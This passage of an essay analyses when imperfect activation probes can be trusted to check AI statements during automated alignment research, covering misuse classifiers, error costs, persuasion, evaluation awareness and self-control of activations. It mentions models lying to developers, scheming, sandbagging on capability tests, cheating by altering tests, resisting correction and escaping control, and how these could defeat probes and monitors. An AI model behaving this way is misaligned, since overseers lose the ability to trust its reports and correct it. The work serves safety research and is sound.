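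Neither probe was trained on very long prompts. The linear probe missed nearly every attack hidden in a long prompt, but it would have looked usable if tested only on short ones. Kramár and colleagues could discover this and choose a better design because they had long prompts with known labels.

They chose the threshold by giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, since real attacks are rare. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.7 per cent would produce 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary requests. One remedy is for the probe to decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. In their tests, this seemed to work better than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The language model had to read less than a tenth of the prompts.

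Anthropic uses a similar arrangement against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The probe sends on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*. The final decision combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1 per cent to computation.

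In a trial on real traffic, the complete system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges, or 500 in a million, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version. The flag rate doesn't measure how many attacks the system missed, but in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the separate classifier picked up partly different signs of harm, so they worked better together.

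None of these probes guarantees that a model's statements are true. Anthropic also used other methods of examining activations when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, but its system card presents them as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Misuse is easier to probe for in one important respect, because experts can usually recognise a request for help with an attack. They can therefore label examples, and a stronger classifier can review what the probe flags. When nobody can check a claim, developers have no similarly reliable way to review the probe's result.

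### Errors people can correct and errors they cannot

If people can undo the harm from a false statement, they may be able to tolerate thousands of misses. What matters then is how far a mistake spreads before someone stops it. If n copies each act on the mistake v times an hour for T hours, the number of wrong actions is

n × v × T.

If 1,000 AI copies each use a wrong figure ten times an hour and someone notices after a day, they will have used it 240,000 times. An employee who uses the figure ten times a day would have used it only ten times. But a developer can correct the shared mistake for every copy at once, so halving the time to discovery halves the damage.

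Repetition can also make a mistake easier to discover. If each use has a 2 per cent chance of alerting someone, the chance that at least one of 100 uses does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Repetition helps much less in a field where people can't recognise the mistake. If the chance per use is one in 10,000, the chance of an alert within 100 uses is only about 1 per cent. Karnofsky's comparison of imperfect safeguards to a bed net with holes therefore works best for mistakes that people can notice and repair.

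When harm is permanent, a single miss may be too many. Suppose ten of the 2,000 false statements in the unchecked fields would each cause permanent harm if anyone acted on them. If the probe's errors are independent, its chance of catching all ten is r¹⁰, where r is its recall.

| Recall | Chance of catching all ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99% |

If the ten statements are instead one mistake repeated by ten copies, the probe will probably catch all of them or none. With a recall of 50 per cent, it still misses five on average, but it is now equally likely to prevent all the harm or none of it. We therefore can't tell from average recall alone how likely the probe is to miss all ten.

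The bootstrapping argument depends on an AI system being right at least once when an error may be irreversible. At some point, a system that helps with safety research may tell its developers that a more capable successor is safe to release. If that is false and the successor can resist correction, the developers may be unable to undo the release. Asking a thousand copies of the first system would add little, because they would probably share the same mistake, and a probe might miss it in all of them. The developers would do better to delay the release and run tests that don't rely on the system's judgment, which might reveal the error while they can still correct it.

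## Which abilities would have to stay limited for imperfect probes to be enough?

A system can be far better than people at some things without making a truth probe less reliable, so it matters which things they are. In his 2023 interview with OpenAI's Jan Leike, Filan asked whether it would be a problem if an automated alignment researcher were superhuman at some of its tasks. Leike answered that knowing a lot of facts "isn't particularly scary". He was more worried that a system that had taken over most of the research would lie to its developers or try to escape their control. He proposed measuring how well a model could tell coherent lies and get a copy of itself out of the company, and comparing this with how much it could help with alignment research.

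Filan then raised the common criticism that a useful alignment researcher has to be creative, plan towards a goal and think well about how AI systems go wrong, and that a system with all those skills might already be dangerous. Leike thought that the order in which models acquire skills was an empirical question. He also thought the system could manage without long-term goals, because developers could give it small, self-contained tasks, such as suggesting the next experiments after a paper, and combine the results. When Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole project, Leike replied that developers could describe the broader goals in the prompt and have people judge each suggestion.

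Leike's comparison makes sense if the danger is escape, since a system can't escape just by knowing facts. But truth probes can fail even if a model isn't trying to deceive anyone, because it may know things that nobody can check. The four abilities that matter for probes are therefore knowing more than the checkers, understanding and persuading people, noticing tests, and knowing one's own internal states.

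### Knowing more than the checkers

In fields where a model knows more than its checkers, the checkers may mislabel the data for its probe. Tests such as GPQA Diamond give only a rough idea of how often this would happen, because they compare models with individual experts rather than with a well-equipped team.

In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an experiment that would measure more directly how much a team can check beyond its own knowledge. A developer would keep some recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't specialise in string theory would then try to reproduce those results with the model's help. The more often they succeeded, the more they could check. Carlsmith expects such help to have limits. He doubts that a giant team of average crowd workers could evaluate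 new string theory research, even if they split up the task and listened to AI systems debate it.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) expect similar difficulties. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they write that supervision gets harder as the gap between a system and its supervisors widens, especially at machine scale and speed. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-modelling system, whose intuitive understanding of proteins they consider far beyond any human's. Laboratories can still test its predictions by experiment, though.

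### Persuading people

People decide how to respond to a probe's output, so a persuasive system could get them to dismiss a correct alarm. It could also get them to mislabel the probe's training data. If a probe catches 95 per cent of falsehoods but the system talks the checkers out of 30 per cent of the correct flags, they act on only 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67 per cent, of the falsehoods. A model that understands people well is also likely to have a more accurate "what a human would say" feature, which a probe could mistake for the model's own belief.

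The best measurements of AI persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, their effect was 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI's. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

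AI's advantage here seems to come mostly from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A developer could therefore limit this ability by restricting how much the model writes to the checkers, without retraining it.

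These participants were members of the public discussing policy, not specialists with time to look things up, so the results may exaggerate the danger to checkers. But knowledge helped only a little, as AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a checker who labels a statement straight after reading the model's case for it would feel the full effect.

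### Noticing tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer's tests won't accurately measure how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a model lies in 2 per cent of the conversations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, it will lie in only 0.4 per cent of test conversations. The developer will estimate about a fifth of the true rate of lying in ordinary use, and the few lies she collects may be unlike the rest. This matters most for lie probes, which need examples of lies the model would really tell. A truth probe tested on statements that people wrote depends less on how the model behaves, though the model's activations might still differ between tests and ordinary use.

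*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of evaluations from 333 of real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors. The best was Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, so current models may well do better.

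These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested. For that, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. This is a lower bound, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Knowing one's own internal states

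A model that could deliberately change its own activations might make a probe give the wrong answer. Carlsmith warns that such a model could mislead transparency tools in general, which would include truth probes. AwarenessBench found models weak at self-knowledge, but it tested abilities like knowing which questions they could answer, which is very different from controlling their own activations. Detectors that read activations did much worse on models trained to lie, but those models may have learned to lie without knowing anything about their activations. OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, meaning that overseers have a harder time telling what the model is doing.

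A developer has to define any limit on this ability in terms of the probe itself. For example, they could require that the probe's recall stay nearly the same when the model has a reason to hide something.

### The argument without "human-level"

With these abilities listed, we can restate the bootstrapping argument without the phrase on which most of its original premises relied. A developer can rely on a system's statements in a particular field if:

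1. she has validated the probe on labelled statements from that field, or has shown that it transfers there from fields where the questions and the gap between model and checkers are similar;
2. each of the four abilities is below a level that she set before measuring it;
3. she can afford the errors that the probe is likely to miss.

If this holds for every field in which she relies on the system for safety research, imperfect probes are enough for that system, and it can then help develop better methods for its successor. The system can be superhuman in other ways, such as its coding speed or its knowledge of fields that the checkers can together cover.

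The condition on errors can be written as

N × f × (1 − r) × c ≤ B,

where N is the number of statements in the field, f the share that are false, r the probe's recall, c the average cost of a missed falsehood and B the cost the developer can bear. With 10,000 statements, 1 per cent of them false, and a recall of 95 per cent, she should expect five misses. If each takes a day to put right, she loses a working week.

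She also has to know the probe's recall, r, with some confidence. If the probe catches all of n randomly chosen falsehoods from the field, she can be 95 per cent confident that its recall is above r when rⁿ is at most 0.05. That takes 59 falsehoods for a recall of 95 per cent, 299 for 99 per cent and 2,995 for 99.9 per cent, and more if the probe misses any.

The limits on abilities might look something like this. The levels are only illustrations.

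| Ability | Possible limit | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The checking team, with its tools, labels 99% of sampled statements correctly | Varies by field |
| Persuasion | No more persuasive than a skilled person | Over the limit in unrestricted text, within it at human speed and length |
| Noticing tests | AUROC below 0.6 | Over the limit, at 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Control of internal states | Recall falls by less than one point when the model has a reason to conceal | Unclear |

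A developer who adopted these limits could curb the model's persuasion by restricting its messages, but she would have no equally simple way to counter its skill at noticing tests. She could make the tests more realistic, for instance by using records of real work.

### Which research could qualify?

Carlsmith's analysis suggests where such conditions would be easiest to meet. He sorts research by how people judge it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a model's error rate. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. For what he calls conceptual research, which includes philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some alignment theory, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

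Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part of alignment research, which resembles ordinary science but lets researchers run experiments on models quickly and examine their internals. Developers could then use a great deal of this automated work to test ways of judging conceptual research. For example, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them at first can find them with AI help. But he acknowledges that the case for trusting an automated researcher is itself partly conceptual, so developers can't leave all conceptual questions until later.

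Carlsmith also explains why limits on a system's abilities matter even when people check its work directly. A detective may believe Bob's detailed, consistent alibi, but only because she thinks he couldn't have invented one so good. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. Similarly, developers could train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones they can still check, and take good results as evidence about problems too hard to check. Carlsmith notes that this fails if the model is scheming, meaning it is secretly working against its developers to gain power, because it could behave well on every problem they can check. He finds it plausible that the first systems able to do top-level alignment research won't scheme. If they do, he thinks using them would be dangerous and developers would need very strong ways of checking the research itself.

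### Research that crosses fields

Safety research rarely stays within one field. Whether a new model is safe to release may depend on claims about machine learning, computer security, statistics and human psychology, and on how those claims fit together. Ten fields make 45 pairs, so validating a probe on every combination would take far more labelled data than validating it on each field. A probe might correctly label ten statements from ten fields as true and still miss a false conclusion that belongs to none of those fields.

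Leike's answer would be to divide the work into small tasks. This helps when people can judge the parts separately, but Carlsmith expects that evaluating a paper paragraph by paragraph will often be hard. He cites a 2020 experiment by the research group Ought, in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than having one person do the whole task.

A better answer is to rely on the system only for the parts that qualify. If it proposes a training method and defends it with a long argument spanning several fields, the developer can ignore the argument and test the method. That works for much experimental research, but not for decisions she can't safely test, such as whether to release a system that might resist correction.

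### New versions

A developer would need nearly 12,000 labelled falsehoods to show that a probe's recall is above 99 per cent in each of 40 fields, even if the probe caught every one. The developer would have to repeat these measurements for every new model, and after changes to the software around it.

Developers usually protect against this with a safety margin, but its size depends on how fast an ability can change. On *EvalDetectBench*, three Anthropic models had AUROCs of 0.76, 0.88 and 0.89. If the highest acceptable score were 0.90 and one release could add 0.12, a developer would have to stop at 0.78. Nearly all of the spread in these scores is between the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger models, so 0.12 overstates the change from one release to the next. But the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that a specific ability can improve even faster.

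Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will be roughly continuous, without large jumps unless developers sharply increase computing power or research effort. Developers could then test their safeguards at each stage and prepare for the next few. But this assumption is about general capability, which could rise smoothly while one of the four abilities jumped. The restated argument holds only if each of the four changes slowly enough for developers to notice.

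Developers can choose not to upgrade. Leike pointed out to Filan that an automated alignment researcher doesn't have to compete in the market, so its developers can accept a less capable one that they trust. A company could keep using a validated model for safety research while it tests the next one. This gains less time if a competitor is about to release something much more capable.

### Unreliable measurements

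More basically, tests of these abilities may not measure what they seem to. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested up to 37 open models in eight experiments. The best model at recognising tests had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier research. But many of the models were only recognising the format of a benchmark. When the researchers varied the format independently of whether a prompt came from a test, the best score was 0.622 and some apparently good models fell to about chance.

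Behaviour was no easier to interpret. On average, models complied with 18.0 per cent of harmful requests. They complied with 13.2 per cent when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 per cent when it said that the situation was real, so the lower rate with a grader is not clear evidence that models behave better when tested. Nayan and colleagues found that only one of 15 correlations between their measures of test awareness was significant. Probes could still distinguish tests from ordinary use with an AUROC above 0.98 after rewording had pushed the models' own answers below chance. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence that a model can't notice tests.

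*EvalDetectBench* has two problems of its own. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another, and using the same questions for all of them lowered scores by as much as 0.08. Scores also depended on which model had produced a real conversation, which accounted for 11 per cent of their variation. Conversations with Claude looked more like real use to every model, including Claude's competitors. Li and colleagues propose corrections for both problems, but their method still assumes that models answer honestly.

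That assumption is a serious weakness, because a model could deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability. A high score is convincing, since a model can hardly recognise tests or persuade people by accident, but a low score may mean only that the model didn't try. The restated argument relies on low scores, and a model that can tell when it is being tested can choose when to score low. Carlsmith thinks there are possible remedies for deliberate underperformance but counts it as a further problem. Developers can reduce the risk by using several kinds of test and treating the highest result as the model's level.

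### Is an uneven system safer?

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out complex plans across several fields without human help, and that it arguably carries less risk of loss of control than a system with even abilities. Because catastrophic actions rarely depend on just one skill, they regard improvement in a model's weakest abilities as a warning that it may be acquiring the skills it needs for a complex plan. They present this as their own opinion, not company policy, and call for research to test it.

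They also describe the opposite risk, that a system brilliant at coding or science but with little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without foreseeing the consequences. If it said its plan was safe, it would be making an honest mistake, which a lie probe would miss.

An uneven system is safer for truth probes only if the right abilities are weak. A virology specialist that couldn't plan a week ahead would be unlikely to escape, but it might still make claims about viruses that nobody could label as true or false. A system that knew little but was excellent at persuading people would be just as uneven, and worse for the checkers. People or other software can also make up for a specialist's weaknesses.

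### Would a limited system be useful enough?

The argument fails if a system that stays within the limits can't do the necessary research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take roughly this view in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that developers couldn't trust one that surpassed human geniuses until they had solved it.

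*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that the first trusted system needs to follow instructions only on research tasks that would take a person about a year. It could then build a successor that people could trust with two-year tasks, and so on. To oversee a more capable successor, it could train the successor on old forecasting questions, withholding the known outcomes. One reader objected that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where people can check automatically whether it has changed the tests. It is much harder to check whether a change to an AI system will make it more obedient or help it avoid oversight.

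Safety research also requires some of the skills that would have to stay limited. Carlsmith grants that alignment research may require an AI to think about human psychology, game theory and computer security. He considers the extra risk acceptable because models already learn about these subjects from ordinary internet text. The evidence from current models is mixed. Agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 have done useful alignment research on problems with clear scores, which suggests that a system doesn't have to surpass every genius to be helpful. But other recent models are already more persuasive than experts and can recognise many tests, so useful research skills have not arrived before the abilities that make probes less trustworthy.

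### Beyond the limits

Nothing guarantees that later systems will stay within any of these limits. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level. But they don't require their approach to work for arbitrarily capable systems, because they expect to test and revise it as capabilities grow. They say some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

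Those who want worst-case guarantees reply that nobody can safely run the most important test, which is to give a superhuman system a real chance to take over and see what it does. Carlsmith agrees that this test can't be run, but says that evidence from other situations can still justify confidence. For example, before he hands Bob a knife, he can be quite sure that Bob won't stab him. But people have long experience with others like Bob and none with superhuman AI. A truth probe has the same problem once a system knows things that no person or experiment can confirm.

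Leike told Filan that aligning superintelligence would require much more confidence than a set of empirical evaluations could give. He hoped for some formal verification, or a learning algorithm with theoretical guarantees, though he didn't know what would be possible. He expected the first automated researchers to start by aligning the next version of themselves, which would be better placed to align superintelligence.

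So the restated argument could justify using imperfect probes for a while, but not on a system that exceeds the limits. Before such a system exists, earlier systems would have to help find a method that doesn't depend on those limits.
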